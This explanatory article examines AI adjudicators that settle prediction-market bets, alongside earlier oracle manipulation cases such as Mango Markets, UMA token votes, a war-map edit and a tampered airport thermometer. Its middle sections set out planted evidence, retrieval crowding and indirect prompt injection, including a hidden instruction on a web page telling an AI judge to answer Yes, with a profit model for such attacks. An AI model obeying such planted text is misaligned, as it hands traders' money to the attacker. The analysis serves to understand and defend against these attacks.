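# AI agents that settle disputes by reading the web, and the incentive to plant what they read

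## How an AI adjudicator reads the web, and when deceiving it pays

An AI adjudicator is a language model whose verdict on a disputed fact or claim decides a payment, a ranking or an approval. It usually works as an agent, a program in which the model chooses each step, such as running a search or opening a page, until it has an answer. Several companies now offer such adjudicators to settle bets, because human arbitration is slow and expensive. The adjudicator gets all its information about an event from the pages it reads, so anyone with money on the verdict has a reason to change those pages.

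The bets in question are mostly placed on prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. In the common form, described in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 30 cents implies that traders see a 30 percent chance. Once the date has passed, someone or something has to decide the outcome, and therefore who gets the money. This decision is called the resolution. The mechanism that tells the market what happened in the outside world is called an oracle. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) quotes a 2011 remark about Bitcoin in which Mike Hearn used the word, and the difficulty has changed little since. Many computers jointly keep a blockchain, and each must be able to repeat every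 computation and get the same result, but a request to a website can return something different each time. Programs that run on a blockchain therefore cannot look anything up, and depend on an outsider whose honesty they cannot check.

### From the written rule to the payout

Delphi is a platform where anyone can open a market and an AI model judges the outcome. Gensyn's guide to it, *Create a Market*, uses the worked example "Did it rain in Los Angeles on April 8, 2026?" The answer is Yes if the Weather Underground page for that day shows precipitation above zero, and No if it shows zero. Weather Underground, a weather website, is the resolution source, which is the page, map, sensor or publication that the rules name as deciding the outcome.

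The market's creator has the most influence at this stage, since the creator writes the question, chooses the model, names the sources and drafts the prompt. According to Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, creators also put up the initial money and keep a position in their own market, so a dishonest one could name a source that is easy to alter and bet accordingly. Other traders can't change the wording and can only look for gaps in it. Such a gap can cause a dispute without anyone forging a page. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported on a market that went into dispute because an interim agreement might not satisfy the word "permanent" in the contract.

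On Delphi, a cloud-hosted model can go straight to the named source. Questions without such a source require a search, as in Kota's system, which was built at Yale and run on 1,189 past questions from the exchange Kalshi. It puts each question into a fixed template, "What is the result of this question", and sends the result to Exa, a search engine that ranks pages by closeness of meaning. A fixed template is convenient for an experimenter, but an attacker who knows it can send the same query a week early, see which pages come up, and write a new page to match.

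Retrieval is the step in which the agent searches for pages and selects the few that the model will read. Kota keeps at most ten, all published no later than one day after the market's resolution date. This filter keeps out later material but does not check who wrote the earlier material or why. An interested party can try to get a page into the ten with the methods marketers use to climb search rankings. Pushing a true page out would also work. In one of Kota's failures, missing information was enough to produce the wrong verdict. The question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the fifty-first season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but the ten retrieved sources listed confirmed hosts without mentioning him, and all three models in the test answered No, citing his absence. No attacker was involved, but one who could fill the ten slots with respectable, slightly outdated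 articles would get the same verdict without publishing anything false.

The system collects the titles, addresses and publication dates of the sources that survive the search, along with extracted highlights, into what Kota calls an evidence packet. An attacker can also exploit the highlights, which may include a page's decisive-looking opening lines but omit a correction further down. All three models receive the same packet, so one planted page reaches all of them. The system then builds a prompt from the question, the resolution criteria, the date and the packet, and each model returns YES or NO with a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a written explanation.

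The last steps of settling a market on Delphi are partly manual. Gensyn's *Settling a Market* describes the rules for the test version of the platform. The creator had 24 hours after closing to run the prompt, paste in the model's output and select the outcome it indicated. The market page then publicly displayed the prompt and output together, and holders of winning positions claimed their money. If the creator missed the deadline, the creator lost the initial deposit and everyone else got a refund. A creator who had bet more than the deposit on the losing side would therefore have done better to miss the deadline. Gaspar's *Innovations in Prediction Markets* describes a different arrangement on the live platform, under which traders receive the value of their positions at the closing price, so creators have less to gain from stalling.

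Delphi also offers a "verifiable" route, in which an open model runs in a controlled environment and produces a receipt. Anyone can repeat the run and check that the same inputs give the same answer. But the local model has no internet access, so the creator has to copy the weather data into the prompt. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* acknowledges that if a creator enters a wrong oil price, the receipt will still confirm that the model computed correctly from it. Caldarelli notes the same limit in Oraclize, an early oracle whose cryptographic proofs could show that nobody had altered the data in transit, but not that the data was true.

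Some systems allow time for objections before paying out. UMA, the oracle that Polymarket uses, accepts a proposed answer if nobody challenges it within a period of two hours to two days, and Kota puts the share of challenged proposals at about 1.5 percent. An oracle's report layer gives the first answer, and its dispute layer can overturn that answer. If an oracle has a dispute layer, an attacker has to fool the adjudicator and then either escape notice or win the dispute.

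### Changing the event, the evidence or the instructions

The simplest way to interfere is to change the event itself. Nobody can control whether it rains in Los Angeles, but a speaker can use a particular word because friends have bet on it, and a company can make an announcement a day early. The adjudicator's verdict is then correct, so better reading would not help. Any remedy would have to come from the choice of questions and from the law.

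Planted evidence is false or misleading content placed where an AI adjudicator will retrieve it and treat it as a fact about the world, such as a page that reports 0.02 inches of rain on a dry day. It doesn't change the event itself. Tampering with a measuring instrument, as suspected with the Paris airport thermometer, is a borderline case. It counts as planted evidence if the rule refers to the actual weather, but if the rule refers to the recorded figure, the tampering changes the event that people bet on.

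In indirect prompt injection, by contrast, the page contains text that the model takes as a command, though it came from a third party rather than the user. The doctored weather page would carry a line, perhaps in white letters on a white background, instructing any AI judge to answer Yes. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it on real products of the time. It showed that text on a web page, even text invisible to human visitors, could steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser when the sidebar read the page. It also found that an injected model might run further searches for evidence supporting the planted claim, or summarise the results wrongly. An adjudicator compromised in this way could give the verdict the attacker wanted and cite respectable sources for it.

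Such an attack is possible because a language model receives its commands and its data in the same stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. Attackers once slipped database commands into the fields of web forms, and programmers solved the problem by passing the user's entry to the database separately, so that the software can never execute it. A language model has no such separation, because it takes one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one, whoever wrote the earlier ones. In Delphi's template for local models, for example, the instructions end with the words "Web page data below:" and the web page follows.

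Developers can mark off outside text and train models to give it less authority, and how often current models obey commands planted in that text varies widely by model and set-up. David C thinks the problem may never be fully cured, and advises builders to limit the harm a confused model can do, chiefly by restricting its tools and privileges. That is sensible advice for an assistant that handles email, but it gives an adjudicator much less protection, because the attacker wants a wrong Yes or No answer, and the model can give one without any tools.

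The distinction between planted evidence and injected instructions also matters for defence. A well-made false weather report could mislead a careful human, whereas a line telling the judge how to rule would only make a human suspicious. A model that perfectly ignored every command in a web page would still be vulnerable to the false report, because the report can mislead it without containing a command.

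### When an attack pays

Let $p$ be the probability that the attack succeeds, $G$ the gain if it does, $C$ the cost of carrying it out, $q$ the chance of punishment and $F$ the size of the punishment. The attack is worth making when

$$pG > C + qF.$$

For a bettor, $G$ is the winnings after subtracting the price of the contracts, and $C$ has to include the stake that the bettor can expect to lose when the attack fails. It is easier to count in contracts. Suppose that the bettor buys $n$ of them at a price $\pi$, each paying $1 on a false Yes, and let $K$ stand for the expense of planting the pages alone. The condition becomes

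$$n(p - \pi) > K + qF.$$

In an invented case, the day in Los Angeles was dry and Yes contracts are selling for 10 cents. A bettor judges that a few planted pages, costing $500 to make and promote, have a 25 percent chance of producing a Yes. A 5 percent chance of a $10,000 penalty adds an expected cost of another $500.

| | 2,000 contracts | 20,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $200 | $2,000 |
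| Expected payout | $500 | $5,000 |
| Planting the pages | $500 | $500 |
| Expected penalty | $500 | $500 |
| Expected profit | −$700 | +$2,000 |

The two columns have the same pages and the same adjudicator, and differ only in the size of the bet, which the bettor chooses. The deception breaks even at about 6,670 contracts, a stake of roughly $667. A job applicant who hides a command in a CV can win only one interview, however easy the software is to deceive, and a party to an insurance claim or an escrow can win at most the sum in the contract. A bettor can first assess how weak the resolution source is, then choose the size of the bet and therefore the possible gain.

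Delphi lists the model, the prompt and the data sources on each market's page so that traders can judge how the market will settle. An attacker can use the same information to rehearse, running the published prompt on draft pages until one works. On the verifiable route, the rehearsal is exact because the same inputs always give the same answer, although the attacker must still guess what the creator will paste in.

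No bet is large enough to be profitable if the chance of success is below the price of the contract, so the tempting targets are outcomes that other traders have nearly ruled out and are selling for pennies. Those may also be the outcomes that the most pages contradict. Large orders also push up the price. On Delphi, each further purchase on one side costs more than the last, and all winnings come out of a common pool, so an attacker can't win more than the pool holds. A big late bet on an unlikely result also attracts attention, which raises $q$. My invented figures hold the price and the penalty constant, which a real attacker could not do. However, one altered page may settle several markets at once, which increases the gains without adding to the expense of altering it.

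Oracle designers have long worked with this inequality from the defender's side. According to Kota, UMA aims to ensure that buying enough tokens to control its vote costs more than any profit from doing so. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* illustrates the danger with a gambler who bets heavily on rain and then bribes the voters or buys up tokens. Replacing the voters with a language model removes that route but opens another. In a January 2026 proposal, the venture investor a16z crypto argues that the new route is more expensive because a model's outputs are harder to edit than a Wikipedia page. An adversary would have to corrupt the model's sources or its training data, both "costly and uncertain". That is plausible when the adjudicator draws on several large news organisations, but if it takes its answer from a Wikipedia page, an adversary can change the answer by editing that page.

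### Where such adjudicators are in use

Delphi is the clearest deployed case. Gensyn says it is live on its main network, and Gaspar, a strategist at the trading firm FalconX, dates the launch to April 2026 and knows of few if any other platforms that use AI this way. FalconX discloses that it may have a financial interest in the assets it writes about. According to its profile on the data site Dune, Rain, another betting protocol, can use an AI oracle to resolve its public markets, with an AI "judge" and human oracles for disputes. Kota also counts UMA's OOTruthBot as deployed. The bot answers questions for about half a cent each and can return "Too Early" when there is too little evidence.

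Escrow between software agents is at an earlier stage. Programs can already pay one another through standards such as Coinbase's x402, but x402 does not specify what happens when the buyer and seller disagree about the work, as GenLayer points out. GenLayer is a blockchain project that wants to settle these disputes, and its contracts can read live web pages and put the question to a panel of models. This account comes from GenLayer itself, and it is better evidence of what the software can do than of how many people rely on it.

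Using AI adjudicators for insurance is still a proposal. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, from the oracle company Chainlink, lists parametric policies, which pay a fixed sum when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, as a possible application alongside prediction markets. Chainlink has also published *AI-Powered Prediction Market* (2025), a complete demonstration that it labels an educational example. Advertising review, manuscript review and fact-checking raise the same problem wherever a model's verdict counts, though there a successful deception gains an approval, a score or a label, and a person may make the final decision.

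Neither of the two best-known prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, has announced that it lets AI make the final decision on outcomes. Kalshi's own team makes that decision, with a board committee for ambiguous cases, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. Kalshi has an AI agent, Harrison, but The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts* says its job is to test the wording of contracts. Polymarket was testing a rebuilt protocol in October 2026. Smith (2026), in *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets*, lists "modular oracles" among its features, but that term could mean many things. Token holders still vote on disputed Polymarket bets that reach UMA's final stage.

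## Oracle attacks before AI: the Mango Markets price and the Polymarket token vote

People attacked oracles for money well before anyone proposed a language model as the judge. In October 2022 a trader drained Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange, by pushing up a price that its oracle reported. In March 2025 the token holders who settle Polymarket's disputes ruled that the United States and Ukraine had agreed to a deal that nobody had signed. In both cases, people who could profit from an answer could also influence it.

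### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was an exchange run by smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out trades and loans automatically. Customers could borrow against their holdings on the exchange, which the contracts valued using prices from an oracle. Those holdings could include Mango's own token, MNGO, which so few people traded that a single buyer could move its price a long way.

Avraham Eisenberg was that buyer. According to *Judge Overturns Key Convictions in $110M Mango Markets Crypto Case*, prosecutors said he used two accounts to sell himself futures tied to MNGO, building a large position that would gain if the token rose. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges whose prices fed the oracle. As the price climbed, Mango's contracts counted his paper profit as collateral, and he borrowed other customers' assets against it. Gensyn puts the amount he took at roughly $114 million.

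A hypothetical example shows why this paid. A buyer holds ten million tokens priced at 4 cents each, worth $400,000 in total. If the buyer can lift the price to 80 cents, even for half an hour, those tokens count as $8 million of collateral. The cost of moving the price does not depend on how many tokens the buyer already holds, so a larger position makes the attack more profitable, just as a larger bet does on a prediction market.

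Eisenberg had changed the actual trading price of MNGO, and the oracle reported that price correctly.

Eisenberg soon identified himself and called the operation a "highly profitable trading strategy". Prosecutors charged him in January 2023, and a jury convicted him in April 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated two of the convictions and acquitted him on the third, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

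The judge overturned the convictions partly because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico but was tried in New York. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), prosecutors tied the case to New York because a vendor's staff in Manhattan had helped identify the manipulation and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw tokens. The judge held that neither was an essential part of the alleged crimes. On the wire fraud charge, he also found no material misrepresentation, citing "insufficient evidence of falsity", as quoted in *Judge overturns fraud convictions in Mango Markets exploit case*. When he ruled, the Justice Department could still retry the two vacated charges, and civil suits by two federal regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, were open.

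Someone who moves a real price may not have lied to anyone, but someone who publishes a forged weather report has made a false statement, so the finding on falsity would probably be harder to use as a defence. The ruling also did not make price manipulation lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court judged the trades on outside exchanges by their effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's own code allowed. Still, the prosecution failed after more than two years, so the next attacker will expect a lower chance of punishment.

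### How Polymarket's token vote works

On Polymarket's international site, most markets settle through UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750, and anyone who disagrees has two hours to object by posting an equal bond. If nobody objects, the market pays out and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. The first objection leads to a new proposal, and if someone objects to that too, the question goes to UMA's token holders. They debate on Discord for a day or two and then vote for about 48 hours, according to Polymarket's documentation. Trading continues throughout, so voters can still buy contracts on the outcome.

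The vote is token-weighted, so each holder's vote counts in proportion to the tokens they have staked, or locked up in UMA's contract. Voters submit sealed votes and reveal them later. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a holder who votes with the losing side or fails to vote loses 0.1 percent of their stake to the winners. At least 5 million tokens must take part and 65 percent of staked tokens must agree, or the question goes to another round. Gensyn instead describes a simple majority, so the two accounts differ on how many tokens an attacker would need.

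A vote is "wrong" if it differs from the majority. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains why this rule should encourage honest voting. Everyone wants to vote with the majority, and the truth is the most natural answer for strangers to converge on. If an attacker buys tokens and votes for a falsehood, bystanders should rush in to vote honestly and collect the attacker's penalty. Token holders also have a longer-term reason to be honest, because the token loses value if people stop trusting the oracle.

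The penalty is small, however. A holder with 5 million tokens who votes on the losing side forfeits 5,000 of them. At the May 2026 price of 51 cents (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*), those tokens are worth $2,550, which is also the whole reward that honest voters would share for defeating that holder. A fall in the token's price is a stronger deterrent, but only if a false verdict would damage UMA's reputation enough to cause one. A 10 percent drop would cost the same holder about $255,000.

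### The Ukraine minerals vote

The market asked whether Ukraine would agree to a deal giving the United States access to its rare-earth minerals before April 2025. It settled as Yes on 25 March, although no deal had been confirmed. Traders had put about $7 million into it.

Most accounts blame one large holder. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* cites a report that a single holder used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, roughly 25 percent of the votes. Gensyn puts the share above 25 percent and says the holder forced the result. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* names a wallet, BornTooLate.eth, but attributes only about 1.3 million tokens to it. The same article says the attack doesn't seem to have earned any of the participants much.

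A quarter of the votes cannot win a ballot that needs half, let alone 65 percent, so many other people must have voted Yes too. Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten suggests why. In February the two countries had seemed to agree, but the oracle did not count this. In March a group of Yes holders tried again, choosing a time when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting. They argued that the February agreement had qualified after all, and the vote moved toward Yes. With two minutes left, an employee announced that Polymarket's view was No. Voters nearly always follow such guidance, but this time they did not have time to switch. The staff did not want to be seen losing, so they changed their view to Yes, and the final count was 99 percent Yes.

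The two accounts are compatible, because a large block of tokens makes one side look like the winner, and voters who lose money by being in the minority then have a reason to join it. A year later, Polymarket's staff stepped in earlier in another market. Traders had bet about $12 million on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026, and Trump told reporters that he had. As Devor reports, a voter with roughly 10 percent of the vote announced a Yes on Discord, and the odds of Yes rose as high as 96.5 percent. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the market settled as No. Polymarket's website calls the token holders "an impartial arbiter", but the company's statement evidently influenced the result more than the voter with a tenth of the votes did.

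After the minerals vote, Polymarket acknowledged that the result had gone against its users' expectations but refused to issue refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

### Zelensky's suit

Some disputes arise without an attacker. One market asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, without a tie. *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* notes that outlets including the BBC and the *New York Post* called the outfit a suit. Token holders had earlier ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit, so they had to choose between their own precedent and the press. They chose No. A menswear writer quoted by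 Astral Codex Ten thought that the outfit met the technical definition but that most people wouldn't call it a suit.

Reported trading volumes for the Zelenskyy suit market differ. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) gives over $200 million, The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* gives $242 million, and a later article in The Defiant gives $237 million. All three figures overstate traders' losses, because volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands.

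The losers accused large holders of rigging the vote, and UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied it. Either answer was defensible, so the outcome alone can't show whether the vote was rigged. An ambiguous question also helps dishonest voters hide, because nobody can prove that their votes were false.

### Who votes, and what they have bet

Three investigations in May 2026 examined the voters. Bloomberg found that nine anonymous wallets had cast about half of all the votes used to settle Polymarket disputes over three years, as Outlook Money reports. According to CryptoRank, more than 6,400 addresses took part in that time, and the nine were almost always on the winning side. They may decide the results or may be good at predicting them, but there is little difference between the two when they cast about half the votes.

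Osipovich and Kessler (2026) wrote in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* that token holders can vote on bets in which they have a stake. The *Wall Street Journal*'s analysis linked at least 60 percent of active voters to Polymarket accounts and found that about one dispute in five included a voter with money on the outcome, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power.

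Devor, writing for *Barron's*, got a higher figure from a smaller sample. Of 50 randomly chosen markets that had gone to a vote, 36 had voters with active bets, and in every case the vote matched the bet. This does not show that the voters were dishonest, since someone who honestly believes the answer is No will both bet on No and vote for it. Lambur replied that these votes had not changed any outcome. Polymarket said the penalty for incorrect votes was a strong deterrent, but it is only 0.1 percent of the stake, which is a weak deterrent for anybody with a large bet.

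Buying control of the vote could also be cheap compared with the markets it decides. The Defiant reported in 2025 that the top ten voters held about 6.5 million tokens, around 30 percent of the usual turnout. That implies a turnout of about 22 million tokens, and half of them would cost about $5.5 million at the May 2026 price. Buying that many would drive the price up, and a 65 percent threshold would require more, but the buyer could sell the tokens afterwards. The disputed Iran peace market that Dina reported on in June 2026 had reached $345 million.

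### How rare the failures are

Alexander thinks this kind of reporting is misleading. In Astral Codex Ten, he compares it to judging Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, by stories about cats its cars have run over. He argues that people should consider how often things go wrong, how bad the consequences are and what the alternatives would be. He thinks the oracle truly broke down in only one case he knows of, the minerals vote. He sees the other notorious disputes as honest disagreements over unclear rules.

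The counts partly support him. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed events among the 140,582 they collected from Polymarket up to October 2025, or 0.4 percent. Polymarket told Devor that only 0.21 percent of its markets had gone to a UMA vote in the previous 12 months. UMA has also tightened the first stage, though not the token vote, by letting Polymarket restrict proposals in chosen markets to people with a good record. In the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59 percent and disputes by 68 percent, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025).

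But these percentages give a tiny market the same weight as a huge one. Briefs' *Nine Anonymous Wallets Now Decide $5 Billion In Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 alone, disputes covered about 230 contracts with a combined trading volume of more than $1 billion. Polymarket and Kalshi together traded about $10 billion in November 2025, then a record. The comparison is rough because the April figure includes trading over those contracts' whole lives, but the disputed share of trading volume is clearly far above 0.21 percent.

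Alexander may also underestimate the number of bad verdicts. In December 2025, a $16 million market on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files that year settled as Yes after a token vote. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* found no declassification order and no consensus of credible reporting, although the vote had followed the published procedure.

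A low base rate is reassuring to someone who bets on many ordinary markets. It is weaker evidence about the risk of deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the rare market with an unclear rule, low turnout and enough money on the other side.

### The appeal of a judge with no bet

The company running a market can decide the outcome itself, as Kalshi does, instead of leaving it to token holders. Traders then depend on one firm's judgement, which they may also dislike. When the *New York Times* published an early audience figure for the 2025 Oscars and a higher one the next day, Kalshi paid out on the first, and traders who had bet on the correct number lost.

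A language model seemed to offer a way out of both arrangements. It owns no contracts or tokens, faces no penalty for disagreeing with a majority, and is available outside staff hours. Gensyn illustrates the argument with a potato, which has no information about the weather but gives an answer that nobody's bet can sway. A proposer who has seen the market positions can be swayed. A model would be as independent as the potato and also informed. Gensyn bases a proof about voting thresholds on this argument, and UMA has built its own AI agent.

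A model reading the news in March 2025 would have had a good chance of answering the minerals question correctly, since no news outlet had reported a signing. On the suit question, a model would have had no better definition of a suit than the token holders did. At Mango Markets, even a neutral judge would have reported the MNGO price that Eisenberg had inflated.

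## A war map and an airport thermometer: tampering with the source that settles a bet

When the rules of a bet name one map or one thermometer as the resolution source, anyone who can reach that source may be able to change the outcome in minutes. Eisenberg, by contrast, had to trade on several exchanges to move the price of MNGO. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Polymarket had one suspected case of tampering with a map and one with a thermometer. In March 2026, gamblers also tried to make a reporter rewrite an article that had become the main evidence in a large market.

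### The intersection in Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the fighting in Ukraine, and Polymarket often uses it to settle bets on the war. One market asked whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in the east of the country, by 15 November 2025. Under the rules, which appear in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15*, the town counted as captured if any part of a single road intersection was red on the institute's map by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time that day. The answer would still be Yes if Russia later lost the ground.

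The intersection did turn red, and the market settled as Yes. By the next morning the red patch was gone. Traders had put $1.3 million into the market, and some winners profited by as much as 33,000 percent, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. There had been no sign of a Russian advance to the intersection, and Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town when the article appeared.

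Accounts differ on when the patch appeared. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts it just before 10:48 UTC (5:48 a.m. Eastern) on 15 November, about 18 hours before the deadline. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) puts it on the night of 15–16 November, Eastern time. The deadline fell in the middle of that night, so by the institute's account the patch could have appeared shortly before or shortly after the deadline.

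In the statement, dated 17 November, the institute called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologised to the map's users, but did not mention betting. It also announced that it now posts a note to warn readers while the team is changing the map, and a second note when the day's changes are final. Only the final version counts as the institute's assessment. A market could therefore refuse to settle on an unfinished map, although a dishonest person with editing rights could presumably post the second note too.

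The institute had never agreed to settle bets, and it told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to this use of its maps. It earns nothing from the markets and has no obligation to the traders, so it has little reason to pay for the security that a bet of this size would justify.

On 18 November the institute removed a geospatial researcher's name from its website and from the list of the map's creators. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him, but the institute did not confirm this. Militarnyi's *In November, an ISW Analyst Manipulated the Situation in Myrnohrad* adds that it is not known whether his actions were related to the betting. The institute has admitted the edit, and holders of Yes contracts profited from it. The claim that someone made the edit to win is an inference, though a strong one, because the false advance covered the intersection named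 in the rules at about the time the bet closed. Responsible Statecraft did not connect any winning account to the researcher.

Some traders suspect this had happened before. On 29 October the institute's map showed Russian control of a railway in the city of Kupiansk, shortly before another market settled. Two rival maps, DeepState and Liveuamap, showed no such advance. The discrepancy is much weaker evidence of tampering, since mapmakers working from fragmentary reports often disagree about a front line, and the institute has not disowned the Kupiansk entry. According to Nasha Niva, Polymarket clarified the rules of its later Myrnohrad markets after the scandal.

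### Two warm evenings at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket also offers daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026 it settled them with readings from a station at Charles de Gaulle airport that belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April those readings jumped by about 4°C and 5°C, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Both jumps set the high for the day. On 15 April the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and begun to fall. It then climbed from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while the humidity dropped abruptly.

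A high of 22°C is plausible for the station in April, when the average high is 15.8°C and the record is 28.6°C, according to data.gouv.fr's *Fiche climatologique* (2026). The reading is suspicious because of how fast and at what hour the temperature jumped, and because nothing similar happened nearby. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the 15 April spike, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurance policies, said in DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* that this was "not something weather does on its own".

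Météo-France told DL News that sensor data and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" had led it to file a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. It did not say what the physical findings were.

The hairdryer theory, prominent in press reports, began as a guess by weather enthusiasts and bettors on online forums, some of whom thought a lighter more likely. Hallali thinks any portable heat source held near the sensor for a few minutes would be enough. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported for CNN that nobody had confirmed the cause (*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*). Police and prosecutors were still investigating at the end of August, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026).

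On 19 April, Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city, but the bets still depend on a single thermometer.

### How often a long shot has to work

The two Paris markets together attracted about $1.4 million, each with more than twice the usual volume. In the most striking win, on 15 April, an account called xX25Xx made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 stake. CNN describes this as a bet on 22°C, but Insurance Journal, using Polymarket's data, describes it as a bet that the day's high would *not* be 18°C. The second bet would be much easier to win by tampering, because heating the sensor to any reading above 18°C would be enough, whereas a bet on 22°C fails if the reading reaches 23°C.

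In the condition for a profitable attack, $n(p - \pi) > K + qF$, the price $\pi$ sets the lowest chance of success $p$ at which a bet can pay. At $1 per winning contract, the bettor must have held about 21,517 of them, which is the profit plus the stake. The average price was therefore

$$\pi = \frac{119}{21{,}517} \approx 0.0055,$$

or just over half a cent. Leaving aside expenses and punishment, someone who planned to tamper with the sensor would break even on this bet if the tampering worked about 0.6 percent of the time, or once in 180 attempts. DL News reports two other winning bets, which needed better odds.

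| Bet | Stake | Payout | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against 18°C, 15 April | $119 | $21,517 | 0.6% |
| On 21°C, 6 April | $735 | about $14,000 | 5% |
| On 22°C, 15 April | $500 | just over $3,000 | 17% |

In the Myrnohrad market, a profit of 33,000 percent implies that the luckiest buyers paid about 0.3 cents for a share that returned $1. At that price, they needed such bets to succeed only about 0.3 percent of the time to break even.

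Expenses and punishment raise these thresholds considerably. Suppose reaching the sensor costs $200 and the expected penalty is $500, as in the invented rain example. The first bet in the table then breaks even at 3.8 percent, and the stake accounts for less than a sixth of that. If the expected penalty rises to $10,000, the threshold is 48 percent. The price of a half-cent contract hardly deters anyone who can influence the result, so the deterrent has to come from the difficulty of tampering and the fear of being caught.

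A winning long shot is poor evidence against the person who placed it. The trader behind the $119 bet staked 20 times the account's usual amount and deleted the account once meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause. That looks bad, but the trader could also have noticed the rising reading before others did and bought the cheap contracts from people who had stopped watching. The second bet on 15 April must have been placed at a different time. A high of 22°C rules out a high of 18°C, so a contract against 18°C should cost at least as much as one on 22°C at the same moment. Yet the buyer of the 22°C contracts paid about 30 times as much for each as the contracts against 18°C had cost. That person may have made a hopeful forecast earlier in the day.

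### Pressure on a reporter

A resolution source can also be a person. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, wrote a few lines reporting that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh, a city near Jerusalem, and injured nobody. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) is his first-hand account of what happened next.

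A Polymarket contract paid out on Yes if Iran struck Israeli soil that day. Its rules excluded missiles that Israel had intercepted, even if the debris caused damage. The outcome therefore depended on whether a live warhead or a fragment had landed in the forest, a detail of little interest to most readers. Fabian's report supported Yes. Traders who had bet on No pointed out that the Israeli military's daily summary had not mentioned a strike. The rules also settled the bet as No if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours, according to The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026).

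The first emails were polite. One man claimed that the city and the ambulance service had corrected their own reports, and asked Fabian to do the same. Fabian replied that, from what the military had told him, it was a warhead, and that the explosion in the video was far too large for a fragment. Someone then circulated a screenshot of his email, doctored so that he appeared to agree that Israel had intercepted the missile and promise a correction. Another bettor offered a journalist at a different outlet a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the text. Finally, a man calling himself Haim sent death threats on WhatsApp, with details about Fabian's family. He said he stood to lose $900,000 and would spend at least that much to "finish" Fabian.

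Fabian went to the police and published the story. Polymarket condemned the threats, banned the accounts involved and promised to pass their details to the authorities. Fabian told The Washington Post that he had considered giving in, because the detail hardly mattered. He decided against it partly because he expected the same people to make more demands. He also worries that another reporter might accept the money.

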